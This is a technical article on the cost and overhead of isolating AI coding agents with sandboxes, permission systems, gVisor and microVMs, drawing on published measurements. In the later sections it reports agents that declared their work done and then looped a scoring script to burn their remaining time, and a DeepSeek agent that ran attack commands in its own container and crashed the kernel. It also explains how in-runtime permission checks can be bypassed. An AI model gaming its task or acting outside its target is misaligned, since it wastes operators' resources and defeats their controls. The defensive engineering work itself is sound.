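# The cost of running AI agents in sandboxes and under permission systems

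## What sandboxes and permission systems do, and where their costs arise

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model requests an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The actions, called tool calls, include shell commands, file edits and web requests. On an ordinary computer without further precautions, they run with the rights of whoever started the agent.

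A permission system determines whether an agent's tool call may run. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, network addresses and computing resources the call can use while it runs. Both limit what can go wrong, but they use computing time, memory and storage, and they require engineering work and human attention. The proportions change with the number of agents. A developer may run one agent on a laptop, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents on a platform that supports over 380,000 sandboxes at once, described in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

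### One agent at work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a date parser that fails one of its tests. The agent runtime, which is the program around the model, sends the model the developer's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model usually runs on other machines. It replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case the shell command `pytest tests/test_dates.py`, which runs the parser's tests. In the sequence that *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the runtime parses the reply, starts a new process inside the sandbox, collects its output and returns that output to the model. The model might then ask to read the parser's source, then to edit it, then to run the same test again. The runtime adds each reply and result to a list of messages, and the loop ends when the model signals that the task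 is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

While the model generates, the sandbox has almost nothing to do, but it must keep the edited source file, the packages the agent has installed and any test server it has started ready for the next command. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) traced two tasks and found that they used the processor in short bursts around the tool calls but occupied memory throughout. During a wait, another sandbox can use an idle processor core immediately, but before the memory can be reused, the host (the machine on which the sandboxes run) has to move its contents elsewhere. It must then bring them back before the next command needs them.

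The runtime can be inside or outside the sandbox. In DeepSeek's platform, the training and evaluation code runs on trusted servers and sends commands to sandboxes on a separate network through a single permitted path. A developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can leave the runtime on the laptop and confine only its shell commands, or put the whole program inside a container. Using a container confines more, but the container needs a connection to the model and whatever credentials the runtime uses.

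### Before the command and during it

A permission check runs after the runtime has parsed the request and before any process starts. It may apply a rule, such as allowing `pytest` or denying a command that would erase the home directory, or it may stop and ask a person. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the "sandbox mode", which determines what a command can technically do, from the "approval policy", which determines when the agent must stop and ask. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* makes the same distinction for Claude Code.

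Permission checks and sandboxes work from different information. A permission check on a shell command uses only the text of the request. The command `pytest tests/test_dates.py` looks harmless, but it runs whatever code the test files contain or import, possibly including a package that an attacker has altered. If that package tries to change a startup file in the developer's home directory, the permission check has already finished and can't stop it. The sandbox can still block the write because the operating system applies the restrictions to the command and every process it starts, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains.

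A sandbox limits what an agent can access but doesn't check whether an action within those limits is sensible. Anthropic warns that an agent that can write to a project directory can still damage the project, and that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read. A permission rule or an attentive person might prevent either, although people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

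A permission system inside an agent's runtime is a poor substitute for a boundary outside it. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, its tools to system calls, and the runtime to the kernel that mediates between them. An operating-system kernel runs at a privilege level that ordinary programs cannot reach, but in all four agents they examined, file access control ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who gains control of such a runtime may therefore be able to bypass its checks. The four agents were open, extensible personal assistants of the OpenClaw type. The study excluded coding agents because vendors control them more tightly, so the finding does not transfer directly to Codex or Claude Code.

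In practice, sandboxes and permission systems work together. Claude Code has a mode in which shell commands run inside the sandbox without a prompt, and only those that cannot run there, such as a download from an unlisted site, go through the ordinary permission procedure. Codex by default asks before it edits files outside the project or runs a command that needs the network. In both products, how often the agent interrupts someone depends largely on what the sandbox allows. A looser sandbox leads to fewer requests but protects less.

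Sandboxes also differ in what they cover. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. Only permission rules govern its file-editing tools, and MCP servers (add-on programs that supply more tools) run unconfined on the host. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine confines these as well, but takes more effort to set up.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

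The main isolation mechanisms differ in how much of the host they share, most importantly whether they share its kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. Programs access its services, such as opening a file or starting a process, through system calls.

| Mechanism | What the sandbox has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The host's kernel, which answers its system calls directly |
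| User-space kernel | A separate program that answers its system calls | The host's kernel, which receives a restricted set of calls from that program |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel and a few virtual devices | The hardware and the host's virtualisation layer |
| Full virtual machine | Its own operating system and a wide range of virtual devices | The hardware and the host's virtualisation layer |

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the Linux kernel keeps apart from the rest. As *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes, namespaces give the group its own view of process numbers, users and network interfaces, control groups limit its resources, and a filter called seccomp restricts which system calls it may make. Forbidding more calls leaves an attacker less of the kernel to exploit but also breaks programs that need them, and an ordinary Ubuntu installation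 needs more than two hundred different calls. The lighter sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code use similar operating-system features on a developer's own machine, without a container to manage.

A user-space kernel is a program that sits between the sandbox and the host's kernel. The best-known example, gVisor, reimplements much of Linux and runs as an ordinary application. When a sandboxed process requests its own process number, gVisor intercepts the call, looks the number up in its own table and returns it without involving the host. For other requests, such as waiting for data from another process, gVisor may make some host calls of its own, but it never passes the original call through. An attacker must therefore defeat both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code. However, each intercepted call takes extra work, and a program that relies on a Linux feature gVisor lacks will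 not run properly.

Virtual machines place the boundary at the hardware level. The processor's virtualisation features give each machine its own memory mappings and its own kernel, known as the guest kernel, and a program called a virtual machine monitor supplies its devices. QEMU, a common monitor for full virtual machines, emulates many kinds of hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built to pack many customers' small jobs onto one server, emulates far less. It has no BIOS, no USB and no emulation of old devices, and in 2020 it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU. The resulting machine, called a microVM, runs normal Linux software behind a hardware-supported boundary but could not start Windows without substantial changes. DeepSeek keeps full virtual machines for jobs such as testing Android software and uses containers and microVMs for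 most of the rest.

These mechanisms can also nest. DeepSeek runs its containers inside QEMU virtual machines, so untrusted code that escapes a container must also escape the virtual machine to reach the physical server.

Any of these sandboxes can limit processor time and memory. A process that reaches its processor limit runs more slowly. Linux tries to reclaim memory from a container that exceeds its soft memory limit, and may kill processes in one that exceeds its hard limit, which can destroy the agent's accumulated work. Limits cap usage without reserving resources, so an operator may admit sandboxes whose limits add up to more than the host has, a practice called oversubscription. This works well until too many sandboxes need their share at the same time.

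Every sandbox starts from an image, a package containing the operating-system files, libraries and code that the task needs. Many sandboxes can read the same image while each keeps its changes in a separate writable layer. A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and sometimes of its memory, that a platform can use to restore the sandbox.

### The costs and what they grow with

A sandbox delays the start of a task because the host must obtain the image, set up the boundary and, for a virtual machine, start another kernel. It then slows execution because extra layers handle some of the work. The sandbox also holds memory while the model generates, and images take up storage. Network access and credentials need supporting services, such as a proxy that admits traffic only to approved sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a service that keeps the real GitHub credential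 outside the sandbox and attaches it only after checking what the agent is sending. People have to build and maintain all this and answer the permission requests.

What matters for scale is the unit on which each cost falls.

| Unit | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Each command | Rule checks, process creation, extra work on system calls, a person's or a reviewing model's decision |
| Each sandbox | Start-up, guest kernel if it has one, writable disk, memory held until it ends |
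| Each host | Sandbox software, local management service, spare capacity, patching |
| Each distinct environment | Building, storing and updating an image |
| Each organisation | Security policy, identity system, shared proxies, the core of an operations team |

Some of the per-command overhead would exist even without isolation. *AgentLens* (2026) traces how frameworks that launch a new process for each tool call make the kernel load the program, set up its memory and schedule it every time. Only the work that isolation adds, such as wrapping each command in a fresh sandbox or intercepting its system calls, should count as isolation overhead.

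On DeepSeek's platform, some costs grow with the number of sandboxes, shell sessions and servers. Each container or virtual machine has its own small proxy program, which relays commands, and a further process for each shell session. Each server runs one service that checks local capacity and creates sandboxes. Other services authenticate callers, choose a server for each new sandbox and monitor the servers' health. The cost of these shared services is nearly fixed, but the operator adds copies of them as traffic grows.

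The storage needed for images depends more on the variety of tasks than on the number of agents. A thousand attempts at one programming problem can share one image, but each different problem may need its own. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes using one general image for every task and having the model install whatever else it needs. This saves storage, but installation then takes time and network traffic in each sandbox.

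A simple formula puts the units together:

Total cost = O + H·h + E·e + S·(b + m·t + n·c)

Here O is the organisation's fixed cost. H is the number of hosts, each of which costs h before it runs any sandboxes. E is the number of distinct environments, each of which costs e. S is the number of sandboxes. Each sandbox costs b to start and m per minute for the t minutes it exists, and it runs n commands at an added cost of c each. H depends on S, because the more memory each live sandbox uses, the fewer fit on a host.

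Writing a policy takes about the same effort for ten agents as for ten thousand. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, for example, includes a short requirements file that restricts Codex to two sandbox modes, and a managed network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The effort of handling those approvals, however, grows with the number of agents.

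In a hypothetical case, an agent runs 40 commands per task, and one in twenty needs a person's decision, which takes 30 seconds. Each task then takes a minute of somebody's time. A thousand agents doing one task each generate 2,000 requests and nearly 17 hours of work, and each agent's sandbox holds memory while the agent waits for an answer. The organisation can widen the sandbox so that fewer commands need a decision, or have a model make the decisions. Codex offers model review for eligible requests, but OpenAI notes that the extra model calls can add to a customer's usage, so the cost still rises with the number of requests.

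## Choosing an isolation mechanism and estimating its overhead

In the cost formula above, the isolation mechanism largely determines b, the cost of starting a sandbox, and c, the cost added to each command. It also affects m, since some mechanisms use memory of their own. Computation has almost no overhead, because a sandboxed program's instructions normally run directly on the processor. Mechanisms differ in the overhead they add when the sandbox starts and when the program makes a system call, reads a file or opens a network connection.

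Published comparisons can mix measurements with figures from elsewhere. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a lightweight Linux sandbox, has a table of start-up times: about 300 ms for Docker, 200 ms for gVisor, 100 ms for Firecracker and 30 ms for bubblewrap. However, Wang and Zheng tested only Sandlock, Docker and a bare machine, and they ran Docker in a different configuration from the one in the table.

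### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the command as an ordinary process on the host and uses the host's kernel to restrict it. On Linux, bubblewrap starts the command with its own view of the file system, containing only the directories the policy permits. On macOS, the equivalent is Seatbelt, where the kernel checks a profile of rules when a process tries to open a file or a connection. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, restricts file access and network ports without requiring administrator rights.

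With any of these, a system call goes to the host's kernel, which checks it against the rules and then handles it as usual. File reads come from the host's cache, and permitted network traffic can use the host's network stack. These mechanisms start quickly and add little memory because they don't need to boot a second kernel or prepare an image.

Overhead rises when the kernel's fixed rules can't determine whether to allow an operation. Sandlock compiles simple rules, such as which directories a command may read, into Landlock and a seccomp filter. A rule that names permitted hosts needs more work because a seccomp filter can't inspect the destination address. When the program tries to connect, the kernel pauses it and notifies a supervisor process. The supervisor copies the address, checks it against the allowlist and makes the connection itself through a duplicate of the program's socket.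 Because the supervisor uses its own copy of the address, the program can't change the destination after the check.

Wang and Zheng measured both cases on a small workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. With fixed rules, the Redis database handled 75,200 writes per second in Sandlock and 75,500 on the bare machine, a difference within the noise. With host rules, the supervisor handles every message, and the median round trip for a 256-byte message rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The extra 35 microseconds would be unnoticeable on a call to a model, but would add 35 seconds to a test that made a million such exchanges in sequence with a local database.

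Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and does not protect against flaws in the host's kernel. Its memory limit counts the address space a program requests, which is adequate for buggy code but weaker than control groups against hostile code. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM for hostile workloads from several customers on one machine.

### Containers

System calls in a container pass through a seccomp filter to the host's kernel, much as they do in a process sandbox. Reading a file takes an extra step because the overlay file system has to find the topmost copy in the image's layers, but the data then comes from the host's cache as usual. The first change to a file from the image takes longer because the kernel copies the whole file into the writable layer. Network packets leave through a virtual interface, and the host's kernel forwards them, usually after translating their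 addresses.

In Wang and Zheng's tests, Redis in Docker reached only about 76% of its bare-machine throughput, and its 99th-percentile latency was roughly three times as high. Docker doesn't slow all network traffic, however. In the echo test, with both endpoints inside Docker, the round trip took 19 microseconds, as fast as on the bare machine. The Redis slowdown may come from the route between the container and the host, but the experiment did not separate the possible causes.

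### gVisor

In gVisor, a process called the Sentry acts as the sandbox's kernel. gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes how system calls reach it. Under Systrap, the default method since mid-2023, a seccomp filter catches the program's call, and the host's kernel sends the program's thread a signal that transfers control to gVisor. Another method, KVM, uses the processor's virtualisation features to switch between the program and the Sentry more quickly.

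In an account of production use at the Chinese company Ant, gVisor (2021) put the overhead of a system call at about 800 nanoseconds with interception, compared with about 70 without it. At that rate, interception adds 30% to a program's running time only if the program makes roughly 410,000 system calls per second. A five-second test run that makes 100,000 calls would take less than a tenth of a second longer. Benchmarks that repeatedly request the process ID measure almost only interception, as gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) points out, so they are a poor guide to the overhead in ordinary programs.

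File reads have more overhead because the Sentry has to find the host file, issue its own read to the host's kernel and pass the data back to the program. Opening a file may also involve the Gofer, a separate process with access to the host's files. Much of this work is the same for short and long reads, so a build that opens thousands of small files slows down more than a program that reads one large file. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, file access is typically affected most, followed by networking. The Sentry uses its own TCP/IP implementation for network connections. gVisor's *Performance Guide* describes it as using the processor less efficiently than other implementations and lacking some of their more advanced recovery mechanisms.

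*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports gVisor's overhead at a healthcare technology company with nine agents in production. gVisor adds about 2 to 5 ms to opening a TCP connection and about 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. The agents wait 500 to 3,000 ms for each reply from the model, so the connection delay is at most 1% of that wait. The file overhead would matter more to an agent that searches large repositories. Maiti gives no test method, so these figures are only a rough guide for other operators.

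The charts in gVisor's *Performance Guide* are even less useful for current systems. They mostly show results for ptrace, an older and much slower interception method. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), the gVisor developer Zach Koopmans replied that the data was about six years old and predated Systrap. Junior's disk test had gVisor running five to six times faster than an ordinary container, which Koopmans took as a sign that something was wrong. An extra layer can't plausibly speed up a disk that much, and a cache may have handled the requests instead of the disk.

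Programs can also fail under gVisor because it reimplements Linux imperfectly. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 test cases. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers and 85.18% in gVisor, and the gVisor rate rose to 86.91% after Tencent's engineers fixed the problems they found. One bug had kept tmux, a terminal program, using 96.6% of a processor core in every agent's container while idle. An operator adopting gVisor now benefits from the fixes Tencent contributed, but may still need to run its own workload in both gVisor and ordinary containers before trusting the results.

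### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

In a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles system calls at close to native speed, usually without involving the host. A program that makes many system calls but rarely uses the disk or network may therefore run faster in a microVM than under gVisor.

A virtual machine loses time on disk and network access. If the guest kernel already has a file in its cache, a read stays inside the guest. Otherwise, the request goes through virtio, a standard interface between virtual machines and their devices. As Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Airlock*, the guest's driver writes the request into shared memory, adds the buffer's address to a queue and signals a program that normally runs on the host. That program carries out the request, puts the data in a buffer and signals back. A network packet passes through the guest's network stack,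 goes through virtio in a similar way and then enters the host's network. The signals and the switches between guest and host take up a larger share of the time when requests are small.

In notes on the 2020 Firecracker paper, Lin reports that Firecracker is limited to about 13,000 reads per second for 4 KB blocks and has network throughput of about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 for the host. Neither limit is likely to affect an agent that edits source files and runs unit tests, though a test that reads at random from a large database might reach the disk limit.

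*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent system that gives every job its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that this is the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough. Kata Containers starts a lightweight virtual machine for each container, so an operator can keep using ordinary container tools. Its overhead depends on the virtual machine monitor, which may be Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU. A full virtual machine under QEMU handles system calls, files and packets in much the same way as a microVM, but its extra virtual devices make it start more slowly and use more memory.

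### Start-up time and memory

The figures below measure different things, so they are not a ranking. The first two cover a complete command, while the Firecracker figure covers only the virtual machine's boot.

| Mechanism | Start-up | Memory beyond what the workload uses | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 5 ms added to `/bin/echo` | Supervisor process | Wang and Zheng; median of 20 runs on the Ryzen workstation |
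| Docker container | About 260 ms for `/bin/echo` | Container management processes | Wang and Zheng; same test |
| Firecracker microVM | About 125 to 150 ms to boot | About 3 MB, plus the guest kernel | Lin's notes on the 2020 paper |
| Cloud Hypervisor | | About 13 MB, plus the guest kernel | Lin's notes on the 2020 paper |
| QEMU full virtual machine | | About 131 MB, plus the guest kernel | Lin's notes on the 2020 paper |

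For gVisor, the *Performance Guide* attributes most of the extra start-up time in its tests to Docker, which launched the sandboxes. The time it takes to restore a saved sandbox, rather than start a new one, depends on where the saved data is. *Blink and it's back* (Chen, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that restoring a 2 GiB gVisor sandbox took 939 ms from disk and 71 ms when the host already had the data in its cache.

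The monitor accounts for only a small part of the memory a microVM can waste. DeepSeek's engineers found that the host and every guest may each cache the same image data, and that the host does not get back memory a guest has finished with unless the guest reports it. In a test with Firecracker, Huang and colleagues reduced peak host memory by 40.2% by letting the machines share one host copy of the cached data. However, each guest then needs bookkeeping memory equal to 1/64 of the disk it maps this way, or 2 GB for a 128 GB disk, and peak processor use in the test rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. When they instead had the guests find unused file data and return the memory, the peak hardly changed, but memory use over the whole run fell by 21.2%.

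Memory allocation can also take extra time. gVisor maps a program's memory to the Sentry's and then the Sentry's to the host's, which slows new allocations but adds no overhead once the mapping exists. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) reports an 80-minute test in which one sandbox repeatedly allocated memory while up to seven neighbours, started ten minutes apart, did the same. gVisor was slower than an ordinary container from the start, and both slowed down as neighbours joined because the sandboxes competed for locks in the host's kernel. Firecracker did not slow down because its guest reused memory that the host had already mapped.

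### From slower tools to a slower task

A task slows by a smaller percentage than its tools because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. If tool execution takes a fraction f of the task's time, and isolation makes the tools take a fraction s longer, then:

Extra task time = f × s

Google Cloud defines gVisor's overhead as the extra time a workload takes in gVisor, as a percentage of its native run time. A build that takes 10 seconds natively and 13 seconds in gVisor has an overhead of 30%. In the coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues traced, tool execution took 13 to 24% of the total time. A 30% slowdown in tool execution would therefore make the whole task 3.9% (0.13 × 0.30) to 7.2% (0.24 × 0.30) longer, which adds 19 to 35 seconds to an eight-minute task.

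Those shares are low partly because the total includes the time to start the container and the agent. Without that time, the tool share in the same tasks is 20 to 35%, and the estimated overhead rises to 6 to 10.5%. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports a tool share of 39% across three coding benchmarks. *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports 35% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13 to 48%, depending on the benchmark and the program that runs the agent. If tools take 48% of the time, slowing them by 30% adds about 14% to the task's duration. Faster models would raise the tool share and therefore the relative overhead of isolation.

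This formula can be checked against measurements in *Airlock*, where Abdollahi and colleagues compared agents in a single virtual machine with a design that moves file access, network access and policy checks to a second one. They ran 12 tasks six times in each configuration on a small development board, with three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory in total. In the single machine, the average task took 85.7 seconds, of which 15.5 seconds (18%) was local time, spent outside model calls and remote tools. Adding the second machine increased local time by 33%. The formula predicts a 6% increase in total time, and the measured increase was 7%, to 91.4 seconds.

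The 7% overhead comes from adding a second virtual machine to agents that already ran in one, so it doesn't measure the total overhead of isolation. Separate tests of the connection between the two machines showed much larger slowdowns. Socket throughput fell by 51 to 70%, and small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue took 2.5 times as long. Individual local tool calls took 23% longer on average, with no change on disk-heavy tasks and a 39% increase on network-heavy ones.

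The disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with the second machine, although their local time rose by 8%. The agents happened to take fewer steps, so they spent less time on model calls. An operator who compares only total task times could therefore miss a real overhead of a few per cent, or find one that doesn't exist. Timing the same recorded commands with and without isolation shows the overhead more clearly.

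The formula also leaves out fixed costs. With T as the task's running time without isolation, b as the start-up time, n as the number of commands and k as the fixed delay for each command, a fuller version is:

Extra task time = f × s + (b + n × k) / T

Suppose an agent runs 40 commands in an eight-minute task. Using one Docker container for the whole task adds about 0.26 seconds at the start. Starting a fresh container for every command adds about 10 seconds, or 2%, even if the commands run no slower. Applying Sandlock separately to each command adds 5 ms each time, or 0.2 seconds in total. *TraceLab* (2026) reports a median overhead of 0.16 seconds per shell command in Codex, including scheduling, starting the shell and any approval. Sandlock would increase that overhead by about 3%, while a new Docker container would more than double it.

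Each new connection can also add a fixed delay. Abdollahi and colleagues made each new secure web connection wait until a remote audit ledger had recorded it, which took 259 ms on average. At 14.6 connections per task, the waits totaled 3.8 seconds, about two-thirds of the 5.7 seconds that the second virtual machine had added.

### Where the estimate fails

A 30% slowdown is only an example, and software builds can slow down by much more. They open many source files, start many short processes and write many small outputs, and these are largely the operations that gVisor slows. Builds can also take up most of a task's time. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, tools took between 0 and 86% of each task's time, excluding start-up. If a build took 86% of that time, a 30% slowdown would lengthen the task by 26%, and a doubling of the build time would lengthen it by 86%.

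A slower build can also produce a different result. Tan and colleagues describe an Android project in which one part of a parallel build tried to delete a directory while another was still writing to it. The build failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container, and gVisor's slower system calls made the collision more likely. Splitting the command into a cleaning step and a testing step solved the problem. An agent may mistake such a failure for a bug in the code and make several more model calls looking for the bug. A command that exceeds its time limit can have the same effect. The formula includes only the tool's extra seconds, so it leaves out these additional model calls.

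A program that expects a graphics processor may fail to start in a sandbox without one, or may draw everything on the main processor, which is much slower. gVisor can give a sandbox access to some graphics processors. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran language models on NVIDIA hardware inside gVisor, where they also ran Chrome and Docker, but they had to enable several optional features and work around the way Docker Compose sets up host names. Their demonstration shows that these programs can run in gVisor but does not measure their speed.

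Nested virtualisation means running one virtual machine inside another, as happens when an operator puts microVMs on rented cloud servers that are themselves virtual. Some events in the inner machine must then pass through two layers of virtualisation software. Oracle ran the same Firecracker microVM, with one virtual processor and 5 GB of memory, on a virtual server and on a physical one. The physical server was 3.5% faster at computation, 8 to 11% faster at moving data in memory and 16% faster at sequential writes. Oracle presents these as illustrative results from one environment, and a workload with many small disk or network requests could slow down more.

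Nesting also affects which interception method to use with gVisor. The project recommends KVM on physical machines and Systrap inside virtual ones, where KVM performs poorly. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs in ordinary virtual machines, which they found much cheaper than the physical servers they considered necessary for microVMs. Oracle's test shows that Firecracker microVMs can also run on a virtual server, but an operator would need to measure the performance loss and confirm that the cloud provider allows nesting. AWS runs Fargate, its container service, in Firecracker microVMs on physical servers.

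### How DeepSeek matches mechanisms to workloads

DeepSeek's platform offers four kinds of sandbox, which its engineers call backends, and leaves the choice to the researcher's training or evaluation program. Huang and colleagues rate them as follows:

| Backend | Typical work | Isolation | Resource overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-created function containers | Programming-contest problems, compilation, GPU code | Lowest | Lowest |
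| Containers | Software engineering in full repositories, general tool use | Medium | Low |
| Firecracker microVMs | Security tasks, computer use | High | Medium |
| Full virtual machines | Android, graphics, other complete operating systems | High | Highest |

The function containers suit jobs so short that creating a sandbox would take up a large part of the total time. The platform runs each submitted job in an existing container and then tries to clean up after it. This avoids the start-up delay, but successive jobs share an environment, and an imperfect clean-up could leave files from one job for the next. Function containers would be a poor choice for an agent that installs packages and reuses them over many steps.

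Most repository work runs in ordinary containers, which start quickly and run the usual Linux tools. However, these containers share a kernel, so a kernel crash caused by one affects the others. In one incident at DeepSeek, an agent searched every file from the root directory down, reached a special kernel file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In another, an agent on a security task crashed the kernel by running its attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine. A microVM confines such a crash to the sandbox that caused it, which helps justify its extra memory and slower start for security work.

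The microVMs also required more engineering. Docker's usual storage driver can't keep its data on the kind of layered file system that DeepSeek uses for its containers, and Firecracker has no interface for mounting a host directory in the guest. The engineers therefore had to provide a separate writable disk for tasks that run Docker inside a microVM.

DeepSeek's function containers and ordinary containers both run inside QEMU virtual machines. Many containers share one guest kernel and the virtual machine's memory overhead. If 500 containers ran in one virtual machine, QEMU's overhead of about 131 MB would be roughly 0.26 MB per container. A guest kernel crash would still stop all 500, but the physical server and its other virtual machines could continue. This arrangement doesn't require nested virtualisation, because containers don't use the processor's virtualisation features. A microVM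 inside the same virtual machine would require it, so Huang and colleagues ran the microVMs directly on physical servers in their performance tests.

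## Setting CPU and memory limits for one agent

With any isolation mechanism, an operator has to decide how much processor time and memory each sandbox may use. Each resource has two settings. The guaranteed share is what the host sets aside for the sandbox, so the shares on one host can't add up to more than the host has. The hard limit is the most the sandbox may use, and the limits on one host can add up to more than the host has (oversubscription). In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, these settings are called the request and the limit. Huang and colleagues print a sample request for a DeepSeek container that sets limits of 4,096 MB of memory and four cores.

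Linux enforces a processor limit as a quota of processor time in each short period. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents handle a stream of tasks in one container, limits each container to 400,000 microseconds of processor time per 100,000-microsecond period, the equivalent of four cores. If a container's processes use up the quota, they pause until the next period.

A configured limit may not be enforced. The containers in *AOS-Bench* had an 8 GiB memory limit that the system recorded but did not enforce, and their measured memory use sometimes exceeded it. An operator can test a memory limit by running a small program that tries to allocate more than the limit allows.

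Some limits are only a safeguard against runaway programs. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes running up to 18 agents at once on a machine with 64 GiB of memory, with a cap of about 5.7 GiB on the address space of each process. The caps for 18 processes add up to 103 GiB, more than the machine has, so they don't reserve memory for each agent. An agent running several large processes could also use more than 5.7 GiB in total.

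### Measuring what an agent uses

The operator should first measure resource use without limits, because a limit hides any demand above it. Each agent needs its own control group (cgroup), which can both record and limit its resource use. The operator records memory and CPU use at least once a second and logs when each tool call starts and ends, in order to match every peak to a command.

Sampling can miss the peak of a short burst. The production traces in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* contain one sample a minute from each sandbox, which is enough to show long idle periods but would miss most bursts that last a second or two. Linux also records a control group's highest memory use in a file called `memory.peak`. Zheng and colleagues' prototype puts each shell command in its own temporary control group and reads this value when the command ends.

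Processor use is a poor guide to memory use. Across the ten agent frameworks in *AgentLens*, the rank correlation between processor time and peak memory was 0.54, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. The correlation between the number of processes a run started and its memory was weaker, at 0.13. The process count may need its own limit, which has to be high enough for normal work. Runs of the Swarm framework typically had about 230 processes alive at their peak.

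### Claude Code on 111 software tasks

The most detailed measurements of a coding agent come from Zheng and colleagues, who ran Claude Code on SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems. They ran 111 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, for 144 runs in all. Each run had its own container, with no CPU or memory limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. The team sampled CPU and memory use every second.

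The average run took 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM. Tools took 13 to 24% of that time, the model 40 to 45%, and starting the container and the agent 31 to 48%. Most of the start-up time went on adjusting the ownership of files in the image, a step specific to the way Podman, the container software, was used. Other set-ups may avoid much of this time.

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger share of time for the model than Zheng and colleagues did. They ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with open models on their own servers, and the model took 71 to 98% of the time and tools took 2 to 29%. Their breakdown leaves out start-up. Leaving it out of Zheng and colleagues' runs too raises the model's share there to between 65 and 80%, so the two studies disagree less than they first appear to.

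Processor use averaged 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, with peaks above 175%. Claude Code used about 185 MB of memory throughout the task, and its tools added bursts that typically raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB. These bursts usually lasted one or two seconds, and memory use could change by as much as 2.9 GB between consecutive samples.

The size of a memory burst depended on the command. File searches added 4.5 MB on average and Git operations 13.5 MB. Test runs added far more, and with Haiku, one in twenty added more than 518 MB. The study's highest ratio of peak to average memory, 15.4, was not typical. It came from a repair to the medical imaging library pydicom, where memory averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB.

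With Haiku, 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB came during tool calls, which took up 28.5% of the time. With GLM, only 67.3% did, so an operator can't assume that memory use stays steady when no tool is running.

Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks. It was barely correlated with the number of exchanges with the model (below 0.11), because a short task with a heavy test suite needs more memory than a long one made of small edits. Three attempts at the same problem took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. These figures cover one task and measure only time, so they don't show how much peak memory varies between runs, but an agent that solves a problem in a new way may well run different commands.

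Agents also repeat commands. Zheng and colleagues defined a retry loop as three or more consecutive runs of the same test command, and found one in 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs. The longest had 56 repetitions. Some memory remained in use after each attempt, up to 502 MB, so a limit that is high enough for the first test run may be too low for the fifth. Failed attempts can use nearly as much processor time as successful ones. In *AgentLens*, the median failed package installation used about 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.0 for a successful one.

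Raising the memory limit doesn't always stop a loop from filling memory. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes agents that declared their work finished and then ran a scoring script repeatedly to use up their remaining time. Each run reloaded its graphics-processor software, and memory filled faster than the system could free it. A higher limit helped but wasn't enough, so the researchers also added a permission rule that rejected commands containing such loops and returned an explanation to the agent.

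### Other agents and frameworks

Measurements of other agents differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because the containers hold different things. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) traced a run of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured desktops for agents that operate graphical programs. It rebuilt the Linux desktop of the OSWorld benchmark as a container and compared it with the original virtual machine. Each had 4 GB of memory and four cores, and received no actions for five minutes.

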